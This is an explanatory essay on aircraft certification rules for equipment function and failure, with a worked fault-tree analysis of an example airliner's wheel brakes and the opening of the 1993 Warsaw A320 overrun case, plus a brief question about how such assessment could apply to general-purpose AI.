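# Intended function and failure analysis in aircraft certification, and what they offer the assessment of AI

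## The two questions aircraft certification asks

In aircraft certification, a public authority examines an aircraft's design and decides whether it meets the safety standards for its class. The authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. The applicant, usually the manufacturer, has to show that the design complies with every applicable requirement. If the authority agrees, it issues a type certificate. GlobalSpec's *Airworthiness*, a textbook guide to the American and European standards, describes the certificate as the authority's statement that the applicant has shown compliance.

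A type certificate covers the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller, meaning the drawings and specifications, not any particular machine. Each aircraft that leaves the factory needs its own approval. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the American federal regulations, this approval certifies that the aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation.

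Much of aircraft certification work concerns equipment such as brakes, displays, autopilots and warning systems. The rules for equipment reduce to two questions. The first is whether the equipment is suited to its job and does that job safely when a trained crew uses it. The second is what happens to the aircraft and the people in it when the equipment fails. The regulations cover the two questions in separate paragraphs, and each requires different evidence, though they overlap in several places.

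### Rules, guidance and industry standards

The American rules for airliners and other large airplanes are in part 25 of title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR part 25). Part 25 is law, so an applicant must comply with it, obtain an exemption, or persuade the FAA that some other feature of the design gives an equivalent level of safety. If a design is so novel that part 25 has no adequate standard for it, the FAA writes special conditions, which are rules for that design alone. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that most recently revised this part of the regulations, some of the special conditions it replaced had been in use for 20 to 40 years.

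The European counterpart of part 25 is CS-25, the Certification Specifications for Large Aeroplanes, which has a different formal legal status. The European Commission's implementing rules are binding in their entirety, as EASA's *FAQ n.19117* explains, but certification specifications are technical standards that EASA adopts, and they are not binding by themselves. They become binding on an applicant when they enter the certification basis, the agreed set of requirements for one project. EASA describes this mechanism for aerodromes, and it works the same way for aircraft. The difference from part 25 is therefore small for a manufacturer in the middle of a project. It is even smaller because manufacturers commonly want both approvals, so where the texts differ they have to satisfy both or negotiate a solution. The two authorities have spent decades aligning their wording.

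The FAA issues advisory circulars (ACs) and EASA issues acceptable means of compliance (AMCs) to explain how applicants can show compliance with the rules. The most important one for equipment failures is the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), better known as AC 25.1309-1B. It lacks the force of law and describes an acceptable way to comply, "but not the only means", so an applicant may propose another method. If the FAA learns that following the circular would not produce compliance in some case, it may ask for more evidence.

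Industry also publishes standards for this work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes ARP4754, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761, on assessing their safety. The FAA accepts the methods in both, "when correctly applied", as valid for showing compliance with the failure requirements, but applicants may use others. Separate standards cover software (DO-178C) and electronic hardware (DO-254). *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group drawn mostly from French aerospace, rail and car companies, places rules 25.1301, 25.1302 and 25.1309 at the top as high-level objectives, with the industry standards underneath as recognised ways to meet them. A hazard that the method in ARP4761 overlooks may therefore still fall under one of those rules.

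### What the rules require

A predictive windshear system, for example, scans for windshear ahead of the aircraft and warns the pilots. Windshear is an abrupt change in wind speed or direction, and it is most dangerous close to the ground.

Rule 25.1301 requires each item of installed equipment to be suitably labelled, installed within the limits specified for it, and of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function. For the windshear system, the last requirement means that this sort of sensor, with this range and this sort of alert, must be a sensible way to warn pilots of windshear. The rule gives no measure of "appropriate", so the assessment depends almost entirely on what the applicant says the equipment is for.

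Under EASA's guidance, that statement has to be specific and detailed enough for the agency to judge whether the system suits the function and the crew's tasks. An applicant who says that a new display will "enhance situation awareness" has to explain further, because a terrain display, a vertical profile and the primary flight display all do that in different ways. EASA suggests that applicants test their wording by asking what decisions the crew will make based on the information, and what other information they assume the crew will combine with it. It also suggests asking whether the statement rests on assumptions about the operating environment, or about abilities that the regulations do not already demand of pilots. EASA expects about as much detail as a pilot's handbook gives, and more for designs that are novel, complex or closely tied to other systems.

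Rule 25.1302 also requires that trained pilots be able to safely perform the tasks associated with the equipment's intended function. For the windshear system, this means they must be able to recognise the alert and act on it in time.

Rule 25.1309(a)(1) requires equipment to perform as intended under the airplane's operating and environmental conditions. It covers equipment required by certification or the operating rules, and any other equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety. The FAA interprets the conditions broadly. They include the full normal operating envelope in the flight manual, any changes to that envelope from emergency procedures, and weather such as turbulence, lightning and rain. They also include conditions inside the aircraft, such as vibration, fluctuating electrical power, heat from adjacent equipment and spilled fluids. The outside conditions considered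 need not be more severe than those established by certification standards and precedent. A windshear system could meet the suitability requirement in 25.1301, because radar is a reasonable way to detect windshear, but fail 25.1309(a)(1) because its particular radar cannot detect windshear in heavy rain.

Rule 25.1309(b) requires failure conditions to be rarer the worse their effects are. For the most severe class, the FAA's guidance gives a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, and no single failure may cause such a condition. The FAA uses the windshear system as an example. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures reduce to a short list: false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the ability to predict windshear. The applicant has to work out how serious each failure would be and show that it is rare enough.

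### An old division

Certification rules paired function with failure before part 25. Part 4b of the Civil Air Regulations governed American transport airplanes in the 1950s, and its section 4b.606 survives in the FAA's *Equipment, systems, and installations*. Paragraph (a), headed "Functioning and reliability", required equipment to perform its intended functions "reliably under all reasonably foreseeable operating conditions". Paragraph (b), headed "Hazards", required designers to safeguard the airplane against equipment that malfunctioned or failed. The paragraph on electrical power also covered both, requiring the power sources to carry the loads when the system functioned normally and the essential loads after an engine or a generator's drive had failed.

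The functioning requirement applied only to equipment that the airplane needed in order to comply with the regulations, while the hazard requirement applied to all equipment. The broader scope of the hazard requirement makes sense because equipment that isn't required can still catch fire.

Neither paragraph mentioned probabilities. Regulators later added them to the requirement on failures, but never to the one on intended functions. In *JAR 25.1309 Equipment, systems and installations*, the rule that European authorities used before EASA existed, paragraph (a) still required equipment to perform its intended functions under any foreseeable operating conditions. Paragraph (b) now required that failure conditions be "improbable" or, if they would prevent continued safe flight and landing, "extremely improbable". British regulators had assigned figures to such terms for Concorde in the 1960s,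 and the FAA adopted figures in guidance in 1982.

In the 1950s reliability was treated as part of functioning, but today most people would look for it under failure. The Canadian aviation authority raised this issue when the FAA was revising 25.1309. It distinguished availability (the system performs its function when needed) from integrity (the system is protected against malfunction), and asked for wording in the failure requirement that would stress availability. The FAA declined, partly because 25.1309(a)(1) already addresses availability and reliability. That answer is reasonable, but a system that is unavailable when the crew needs it has also failed, in both the ordinary sense and the FAA's, so the same outage can count under both the function and failure requirements.

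### Failure, error and failure condition

Three terms do much of the work in 25.1309(b), and the FAA defines them more narrowly than everyday speech does.

A *failure* is an occurrence that affects a component, part or element "such that it no longer functions as intended". The term includes both loss of function, as when the windshear system's receiver burns out, and malfunction, as when a degraded circuit causes the receiver to report windshear in still air.

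An *error* is an omission or incorrect action by the flight crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. A mechanic who refits the antenna at the wrong angle has made an error. The FAA notes that errors may cause failures or influence their effects, but do not themselves count as failures.

A *failure condition* is a state that affects the airplane, its occupants or other people, and to which one or more failures or errors have contributed. The definition takes account of the phase of flight, adverse operating or weather conditions, and external events. One example is an approach through a thunderstorm when the windshear warning is unavailable and the crew has no sign that it is missing. The same failure in smooth air at cruising height would hardly matter. Analysts assign severity to the failure condition rather than the failed part, so they start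 from functions and their effects and only later reach components.

Delseny and colleagues point out that the second term, "error", has another meaning in machine learning, where it is the distance between the function a model has learned and the function its builders wanted. That kind of error is normal in a trained model, whereas an error in the FAA's sense is something a person did or failed to do.

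Failure is also defined relative to an intention. A component fails when it stops doing what its designers intended, so a component that does exactly what they intended has not failed, even if they intended the wrong thing.

### Where the two questions overlap

Section 25.1309 covers function as well as failure, although engineers commonly treat 25.1301 as the function rule and 25.1309 as the failure rule. The requirement that equipment perform as intended is in 25.1309(a)(1). This matters more since the 2024 amendments, in which the FAA removed from 25.1301 the older requirement that equipment function properly when installed. That left 25.1301 to address whether the equipment is the right kind of thing, while 25.1309 addresses whether it works.

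The other complication is that the requirements themselves can be wrong. Suppose the requirements for the windshear system set the alert threshold too high. The receiver works, the software meets its specification, and the pilots fly into dangerous windshear without a warning. Under the FAA's definitions, this is an error in the requirements rather than a failure, but the missing warning still counts as a failure condition, because a failure condition may arise from "failures or errors". The FAA therefore lists mistakes in requirements, design and implementation among the things that any analysis under 25.1309(b) should consider. It repeats the point in its advice on common causes, because a mistaken requirement can defeat several redundant channels at once when all of them implement it.

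The FAA does not ask anyone to estimate the probability of such a mistake. It reserves its numerical values for contributors that are "statistically controllable", and a wrong requirement does not qualify because it is either present on every aircraft of the type or on none. For simple systems, engineers can find mistakes by exhaustive testing and direct inspection. For complex or highly integrated systems, exhaustive testing may be impossible because nobody can enumerate all the system's states. The circular then recommends development assurance, a planned set of checks that people have found and corrected their mistakes. The checks are supposed to establish that the requirements are complete and correct and that the design meets them, with more rigour where a malfunction or loss of function would do more damage.

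This may not protect well against a wrong idea of what the equipment should do. Checking that a design meets its requirements is a well-defined task, but checking that the requirements are right means comparing them with somebody's understanding of what pilots and aircraft need. If everyone on the project shares the same misunderstanding, the check will pass. The form of the failure analysis does not help much either, because its first step, the functional hazard assessment (FHA), starts from a list of functions that the analyst has already accepted. For each function, the analyst examines what follows from malfunctions and from "failures to function as intended".

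The rule does address some harm from equipment that is working normally. The FAA wants the FHA to take account of normal system responses to unusual external factors. For individual equipment that is dangerous in itself, such as a pressure bottle or a chemical store, it wants the analysis to cover normal operation as well as failure. Under 25.1309(a)(1), applicants should also confirm that the normal functioning of one system does not upset another. But these are particular cases, and there is no method for them comparable to the one for failures.

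An FAA initiative called Overarching Properties, begun in 2016, draws the distinction more clearly. It aims to define a minimum set of properties that would justify approving a product regardless of the process that produced it. Delseny and colleagues report three such properties. "Intent" means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. "Correctness" means that the implementation matches the defined functions under foreseeable operating conditions. "Innocuity" means that anything in the implementation beyond those functions has no unacceptable effect on safety. The windshear system with the bad threshold would have correctness but lack intent. Delseny and colleagues note that the properties are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance, but they do put mistaken requirements in a separate category, whereas AC 25.1309-1B lists them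 among the causes of failure conditions.

### Two kinds of evidence

To show that equipment performs as intended, an applicant may use tests, analysis, or service experience with comparable equipment on other airplanes, if that experience is valid for the new installation. Standard laboratory procedures cover conditions such as heat and vibration. The FAA does not set a probability that the equipment must reach under 25.1309(a)(1).

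Assessing suitability for the crew is even less exact. EASA concedes that showing compliance with requirements about human abilities "is subject to a great deal of interpretation", and that findings may vary with the novelty, complexity and integration of a design. It therefore seeks early agreement with the applicant on which features need extra scrutiny, and stronger evidence for the more novel ones. Mock-ups, prototypes and simulators can all help. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew errors, so it relies on pilots, engineers and human factors specialists to judge whether a crew will notice an indication and respond in time.

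Failure analysis is more structured. The applicant identifies the failure conditions and classifies each by severity, which determines how rare it must be. The applicant then shows by analysis that the design meets these requirements, with ground, flight or simulator tests where the effects of a failure are uncertain. For the more severe conditions, the analysis usually includes a probability calculated from component failure rates. The applicant and the authority can disagree about the inputs, but they use the same target for how rare each condition must be.

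Both questions require engineering judgement. Calculated probabilities supplement that judgement in failure analysis, while the assessment of intended function relies on judgement alone. The FAA calls the identification and classification of failure conditions "necessarily qualitative", and it treats a calculated probability within the target range as some evidence of compliance but not necessarily enough. If experience indicates that a supposedly one-in-a-billion condition can occur, the calculation does not make the design acceptable.

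The FAA has also excluded some failures from 25.1309(b), such as those of escape slides and emergency lighting, because it could find no meaningful probability for them. Too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and evacuations vary too much, for anyone to calculate how often a given fault would matter, so the FAA requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead. This is a useful precedent for applying the method to another field, because the FAA changed the kind of requirement rather than accept a number that wasn't credible.

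### The question for AI

Car makers started with failures and took up the question of function later. Their main standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, concentrates on failures. Delseny and colleagues recount that during its revision between 2016 and 2018, engineers recognised that the limitations of equipment could violate a safety goal even when no system in the vehicle had failed. For example, an emergency braking system may misread a scene its designers never thought of, even though every part is working. This led to a separate standard, ISO PAS 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", which also covers foreseeable misuse and functions that use machine learning. The car industry needed this second standard even though it had a mature one for failures, which is fair evidence that the distinction between function and failure is more than an accident of how aviation drafted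 its rules. However, this evidence comes from systems with a fairly narrow job.

Many AI systems are general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and were not built for a single stated function. Such a model may give a competent answer to someone who then uses that answer to do harm. Even a thorough list of malfunctions would not include this case, because no part has broken and the model has done what its user asked. Nor can an assessor apply the test in 25.1301 until somebody states what the model is for. Can an assessor examine harm from a system that performs capably separately from harm caused by malfunction, and if so, against what statement of function?

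## Wheel brakes: a failure analysis with numbers

SAE International teaches failure-condition analysis with the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner. The example appears in ARP4761 and, at greater length, in *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example*, a 2011 companion document that covers the braking system's development. SAE warns that real projects are messier, because work on the aircraft, its systems and their parts often runs concurrently. In *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system* (2015), Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues at Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, rebuilt the AIR6110 example as a computer model and recalculated its fault trees. They published the failure probability of every component, so readers can check the arithmetic.

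### The brakes and their functions

The aircraft, called the S18, carries 300 to 350 passengers on flights of about five hours. It has two main landing gears with four braked wheels each, and a nose gear without brakes.

The analysis begins with the aircraft's basic functions. AIR6110 lists nine, including control in the air, control on the ground, and power generation. Control on the ground includes slowing down, and the wheel brakes supply the main stopping force. At the lowest level, the brakes have four functions: to decelerate the aircraft, steer it by braking one side harder than the other, stop the wheels turning when the gear retracts, and hold the aircraft still when parked. Bozzano and colleagues modelled deceleration and steering.

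In the more developed versions of the design, two hydraulic circuits serve the brakes. The green circuit is the normal one. Sensors read the position of the pilots' pedals, and a computer called the braking system control unit sends each wheel its own command, easing the brake on any wheel that skids. If the green circuit loses pressure, a mechanical selector valve connects the blue circuit, in which the pedals work the brakes directly and the wheels brake in pairs. If the blue pump fails as well, an accumulator stores enough hydraulic pressure to stop the aircraft.

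### From functions to failure conditions

In the functional hazard assessment, analysts work out what happens if the aircraft loses all or part of each function, or performs it without being commanded to. The consequences depend on the phase of flight and on whether the crew knows about the failure. AIR6110 lists five safety requirements for the brakes derived this way. The severity classes in the last column follow from the targets.

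| Failure condition | Phase | Target | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking, with or without a warning | Landing or rejected takeoff | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
| Loss of braking on one side, together with loss of the rudder or nose wheel steering | Landing or rejected takeoff | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
| Braking without command, all wheels locked | Takeoff run before V1 | Extremely remote | Hazardous |
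| Braking of all wheels without command | Takeoff run after V1 | Extremely improbable | Catastrophic |
| Undetected braking of one wheel without command, wheel not locked | Takeoff | Extremely improbable | Catastrophic |

V1 is the speed beyond which the crew has to continue the takeoff, because too little runway remains to stop. If all the brakes come on before V1, the aircraft stops on the runway, probably with burst tyres. If they come on after V1, it may be unable either to take off or to stop in time. The single dragging wheel is in the most severe class, presumably because a crew unaware of it would continue the takeoff with a slower run and an overheating brake.

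A warning usually makes a failure less severe. Pilots who learn in flight that they have no brakes can divert to a longer runway, but they have few options if they find out after touchdown. AIR6110 still sets one target for both cases. The FAA treats loss of a warning as a separate failure condition, classed as major unless the applicant shows otherwise. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the combination of that failure and loss of its warning must be extremely improbable. Applicants may also take credit for what the crew will do, provided that the task needs no exceptional skill or strength. That credit can lower the severity class and so relax the requirements that depend on it. Boeing relied on an assumption of this kind when it classified MCAS, an automatic trim function on the 737 MAX.

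Analysts have to look across systems to assess a partial loss of braking. A pilot who loses the brakes on one side can still keep the aircraft straight with the rudder or the nose wheel, so AIR6110 considers that failure in combination with the loss of one of those two controls. The FAA does not apply 25.1309(b) to one sort of partial loss. Under rule 25.735(b)(1), a single failure in the brakes may at most double the stopping distance, and the FAA considers that limit sufficient because the circumstances of such failures vary too much for anyone to determine their outcome or frequency. However, 25.1309(b) does apply if the failure is a broken hydraulic line that also affects the ground spoilers.

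No test can show whether the list of failure conditions is complete. The FAA relies on experienced engineers and early discussion with the applicant. *Incorporating Epistemic Uncertainty into the Safety Assurance of Socio-Technical Systems* (2017) describes a second look at the aircraft-level assessment in ARP4761, using a checklist of how people, technology and surroundings affect one another. The second look yielded three causal paths that were not obvious in the original, including one between the aircrew and the aircraft's technical systems.

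### Severity and its targets

The FAA defines five classes of severity and gives a target probability for each, as an average per flight hour. In the table, 10⁻⁵ means one in 100,000.

| Class | Effect on the airplane | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Effect on the flight crew | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻³, for reference only |
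| Major | Significant reduction | Distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort, or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ (remote) |
| Hazardous | Large reduction | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Too distressed or overloaded to be relied on | 10⁻⁷ (extremely remote) |
| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the airplane | Multiple fatalities | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ (extremely improbable) |

The targets are approximate. A calculated result may exceed the major target by a factor of two, or the hazardous and catastrophic targets by a factor of three, and still count as "on the order of" the required figure. More severe conditions also take more work to assess. A design review may be enough for a minor condition, while hazardous and catastrophic ones usually need a detailed analysis with numbers.

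The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a rough calculation made for Concorde and the requirements that followed. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed about a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ for all system causes together. Because adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the number because service experience with it has been acceptable, and says that it is not an accident-rate goal.

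Brakes matter for perhaps a minute of a five-hour flight, which complicates expressing their failure probability per hour. Leveson, in *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, quotes a requirement that the probability of unwanted braking after V1 be less than 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over the S18's five-hour flight, that limit equals the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. But where a condition matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA's current guidance requires the applicant to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is. The limit then becomes 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which misses the target.

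Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. Even if a valve fails only once in a hundred billion hours, the applicant cannot let the aircraft depend on it alone. The FAA allows a few exceptions. One covers failures that any knowledgeable person would agree would not happen, and applicants may not use probabilities to argue for it. Another covers failures that are catastrophic only in combination with extremely remote operational or environmental conditions. The FAA may also accept other justified cases individually. The rule protects against errors in estimated failure rates. If a component's estimated rate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, a design that tolerates its failure is still safe as long as the backup works.

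### One branch of the fault tree

A fault tree starts from a failure condition and works down to the component failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the technique in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile system, according to *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016). The analyst joins causes with an OR gate where any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate where all must be present. Probabilities multiply at an AND gate if the causes are independent, and add at an OR gate if they are small. The analysis produces a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the condition.

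Take the loss of all wheel braking in the version of the design with two circuits and two control units. Suppose that the green pump fails. The selector valve should switch to the blue circuit, but if it is stuck in its last position, no pressure reaches the brakes from either side. Bozzano and colleagues give the stuck valve a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the failed pump 3 × 10⁻⁵. Both must happen, so the branch has a probability of

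10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Their model produced six such pairs for this failure condition, and their component figures are enough to reconstruct the total.

| Pair of failures | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Selector valve stuck, green pump off | 10⁻⁵ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Selector valve stuck, green shutoff valve closed | 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Both pedal sensors (two ways for each to fail, so four pairs) | 4 × (5 × 10⁻⁶)² | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
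| Total | | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Bozzano and colleagues report a probability of 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰. Nearly 1,900 combinations of three or four failures account for the remainder, which is well under one per cent of the total. Their computation ran out of time on larger combinations, so the result is strictly a lower bound, though combinations of five failures would hardly change it. The result is about 200 times lower than the target of 10⁻⁷.

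An earlier version, with one circuit and one control unit, had a probability of 1.45 × 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times too high. The main reason was the control unit, not the hydraulics. Nothing cut the unit off once it had become faulty, so it could go on releasing the brakes of skidding wheels when the pilots needed them. The failure of any one of 17 parts of the unit was enough to cause this. Sixteen of those parts have a failure probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶ each and the last has one of 8 × 10⁻⁷, which add up to about 1.45 × 10⁻⁴.

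These inputs are less precise than they look. Boeing supplied the figure for the pump. Bozzano and colleagues got the selector valve's figure by dividing AIR6110's probability of losing the green circuit, 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, among three valves, with slightly more for the most complicated one. They do not say whether the component figures are per hour or per flight. The FAA accepts that failure data are rarely precise and asks applicants to err on the safe side.

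The redundant design does much worse on the dragging wheel. Nine single failures, such as a valve stuck open, can each brake one wheel without command, and the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ against a target of 10⁻⁹. But the requirement concerns *undetected* braking, and the model doesn't include any way to detect it. To reach the target, a monitor would have to miss no more than about one case in 120,000. It would also have to be independent of the parts it checks, or the design would still break the single-failure rule.

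### Failures that nobody notices

The selector valve does not need to operate while the green circuit works, so it could be stuck for months before anyone found out. The FAA calls this a latent failure. Its probability grows with the time between checks and, when small, is roughly the failure rate multiplied by that time.

Suppose the valve's 10⁻⁵ is an hourly rate and mechanics test the valve every 100 hours. Just before a test, the chance that it is stuck is about 1 in 1,000. The branch then has a probability of 10⁻³ × 3 × 10⁻⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a hundred times the earlier figure. That is still acceptable for a hazardous condition but would be far too high for a catastrophic one.

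Before 2024, American rules did not prevent the FAA from certifying an airplane in which a latent failure and one further failure could be catastrophic. The agency says that insufficient standards for latent failures had contributed to some accidents and incidents. Its new paragraph, 25.1309(b)(5), covers catastrophic conditions that arise from two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must first show that it is impractical to add a monitor or another backup. After that, two limits apply in addition to the overall target of 10⁻⁹:

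- The probability that the hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000.
- With the hidden failure assumed present, the remaining failures that would complete the catastrophe must have a combined rate on the order of 10⁻⁵ per hour or less.

If both failures were at their limits, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is ten times too high, so an applicant has to do better on at least one of them. The FAA gives the two simplest solutions. If the hidden failure is present with probability 10⁻³, the active failure must have a rate of about 10⁻⁶ per hour, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If the active failure has a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, the hidden failure must be present with probability no more than 10⁻⁴.

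A worked example in the same guidance shows that a low combined probability is not enough. One part fails at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, so its hidden failure is present with a probability of up to 4 × 10⁻³. Its partner fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour. Over a flight of two and a half hours, the combined probability is 10⁻⁹, but the design is still unacceptable because the probability of the hidden failure exceeds the limit of 1 in 1,000. In another pair, the hidden failure has a probability of 10⁻⁵ and the combined probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. That pair is unacceptable too, because its active part fails too often, at 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. An average over the whole fleet conceals that the few aircraft with the hidden failure would be one fairly ordinary fault away from a catastrophe.

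### Common causes

Every multiplication so far has assumed that the failures are independent. A second hydraulic circuit adds much less protection if a bursting tyre can cut both lines. If a burst that cut both had a probability of 10⁻⁸, it would be more than 20 times as likely as all six pairs in the table above combined.

ARP4761 describes three analyses for this problem. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers check each area of the aircraft for what is installed next to what, including where an installer might route a cable too close to a pipe. In a particular risk analysis, they trace everything that one outside event, such as a tyre burst, a bird strike or a fire, could damage. In a common mode analysis, they check whether a single cause could produce all the failures combined at an AND gate. For the brakes, that cause could be the same manufacturing defect in both pedal sensors or the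 same maintenance mistake on both circuits.

The FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. A shared cause can therefore make a design violate the single-failure rule, as well as make its calculated failure probability wrong. Bozzano and colleagues left common causes out of their model, so their figure of 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ holds only for a braking system whose circuits fail independently.

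### Mistakes that have no failure rate

In AIR6110's brake design, the accumulator is mistakenly placed downstream of the selector valve, on the blue side. When the blue pump loses pressure, the accumulator discharges into the alternate brakes, as it should, but it does so even if the normal brakes are in use. This violates a requirement that the alternate system stay off while the normal one operates. In AIR6110, engineers find the conflict in the third version of the design, when they check the requirements by simulation. Bozzano and colleagues found it in the second version by having software search the model for any sequence of events that violated the requirement. The fix was to move the accumulator upstream of the valve and to give the valve a signal from the control unit.

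This mistake had almost no effect on the calculated probabilities. In the second version, 38 combinations of four failures could cause unwanted braking of all wheels, and 36 of them existed because of the misplaced accumulator. Each was so unlikely that the total probability remained at 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹, the figure for the two pedal sensors alone. An engineer could have spotted the problem by reading the list of combinations, but not by checking the total, which met the target comfortably.

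Software poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. Pumps wear out, so engineers can measure a failure rate across a fleet, but a mistake in a program, like a wrong requirement, is in every copy from the start. Testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁹ per hour either, because that would take about a billion hours without a failure, or more than 100,000 years on one test rig.

Engineers use development assurance levels instead. The functional hazard assessment sets the level according to how severe the effects of a failure of the function could be: A for catastrophic, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. ARP4754 describes the work each level requires for aircraft and systems, and DO-178C does so for software. DO-178C has 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E, and at the higher levels someone other than the developer has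 to verify more of the results. Under ARP4754, independence can lower the required level. If a catastrophe requires two independently developed functions to go wrong together, the applicant may develop both to level B, or one to level A and the other to at least level C.

A level describes how thoroughly people have looked for mistakes. Nobody has a way to convert level A into a failure rate, and the fault tree doesn't require one because it covers only failures that have rates. A final figure such as 4.51 × 10⁻¹⁰ therefore holds only if the design and the software are right, and the confidence that they are right isn't quantified.

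### Confirming the result

The calculations above belong to the preliminary system safety assessment, in which engineers judge a proposed design while they can still change it. The system safety assessment comes later and covers the brakes as built. Engineers replace the assumed failure rates with better data, confirm the predicted failure effects by test, and check that the finished system meets each requirement. The FAA expects the report to state the functions, the failure conditions with their classes and probabilities, the precautions against common causes, the sources of the failure rates, and every crew or maintenance action on which the result depends. If the brakes were acceptable only because mechanics test the selector valve at a certain interval, that test could become a mandatory part of the aircraft's maintenance programme. An aircraft safety assessment then combines the results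 for all systems, because conditions that are minor individually may be severe in combination.

SAE published revision A of ARP4761 in December 2023, 27 years after the original. It gave the preliminary and final assessments of the whole aircraft the same status as those of single systems, and added a method for tracing how one failure leads to others. It also includes the procedure for assigning development assurance levels, which was previously in ARP4754. The largest technical addition is model-based safety analysis, in which engineers model a system and its possible faults, then use software to derive the combinations of faults that matter. Revision A treats the results as equivalent to those of a traditional fault tree and demonstrates the method on the wheel brakes.

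Bozzano and colleagues had already worked in this way, and their experience suggests why SAE wanted the method and what difficulties it can bring. They launched 3,150 fault tree constructions, far more than anyone would attempt by hand, and all but 61 finished. Some trees had tens of thousands of minimal cut sets. The model also produced a few results that its builders could not fully explain, such as a complete loss of pressure that counted as a loss of braking on one side only. They attributed this to how they had defined the anti-skid function.

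### What the analysis takes as given

The analysts took the list of brake functions as given. They took "Decelerate using wheel braking" from the description of the aircraft, and in later steps examined only what happens when that function is missing, partial or unwanted. *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* quotes a critical MIT report, which says that a rival method revealed hazards the ARP4761 process had omitted from the same brake example, particularly in software, human factors and operations.

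The S18's automatic brake shows how the analysis can miss a design error. Besides the pedals, the aircraft has an automatic brake that comes on when its speed on the ground exceeds a threshold. An analyst can calculate how often a fault would keep the brake off above the threshold or apply it below, but the calculation takes the threshold as given. If the designers had set it too high for some landings, the brake would stay off on those landings even if every part worked, and the fault tree would contain no component failure to assign a probability to.

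## Warsaw 1993: brakes that worked as specified

On 14 September 1993 Lufthansa 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Investigators found that the aircraft had been serviceable. Its spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes had activated late because the landing did not at first meet the conditions in their control logic. Thomas (2017) uses the case in *A new approach to software safety using STPA* to illustrate accidents in which no component fails. The case is also a good test of whether the rules on function and failure can catch a mistake in the requirements.

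### The landing

The main source is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). A cold front was crossing the airport as the aircraft approached. The tower reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, but the wind was changing. The flight recorder shows a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

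The crew added 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed, because earlier arrivals had reported windshear. Airbus's manual allowed 15, and Airbus later warned against carrying the extra speed to touchdown.

The pilot banked to the right to counter the crosswind, so the right main wheels touched first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The airspeed was about 150 knots, compared with a normal speed of about 130, and the ground speed was 170 knots. The recorder did not register the left main wheels on the runway until nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Meanwhile, the pilot tried the wheel brakes, found they did not work, and asked his colleague for help. The crew also set the reverser levers to full about four seconds after first contact.

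| Device | Condition for release | Time after first contact |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, or wheels on both sides turning faster than 72 knots | 11 seconds to full extension |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs | 12 seconds to first movement, 14 to full reverse |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both sides turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed | About 13 seconds |

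The commission gives two different conditions for the wheel brakes. Its account of the flight mentions a wheel speed of 72 knots, while its description of the braking system gives the 80% figure in the table. An analysis from the University of Bielefeld also uses 80%.

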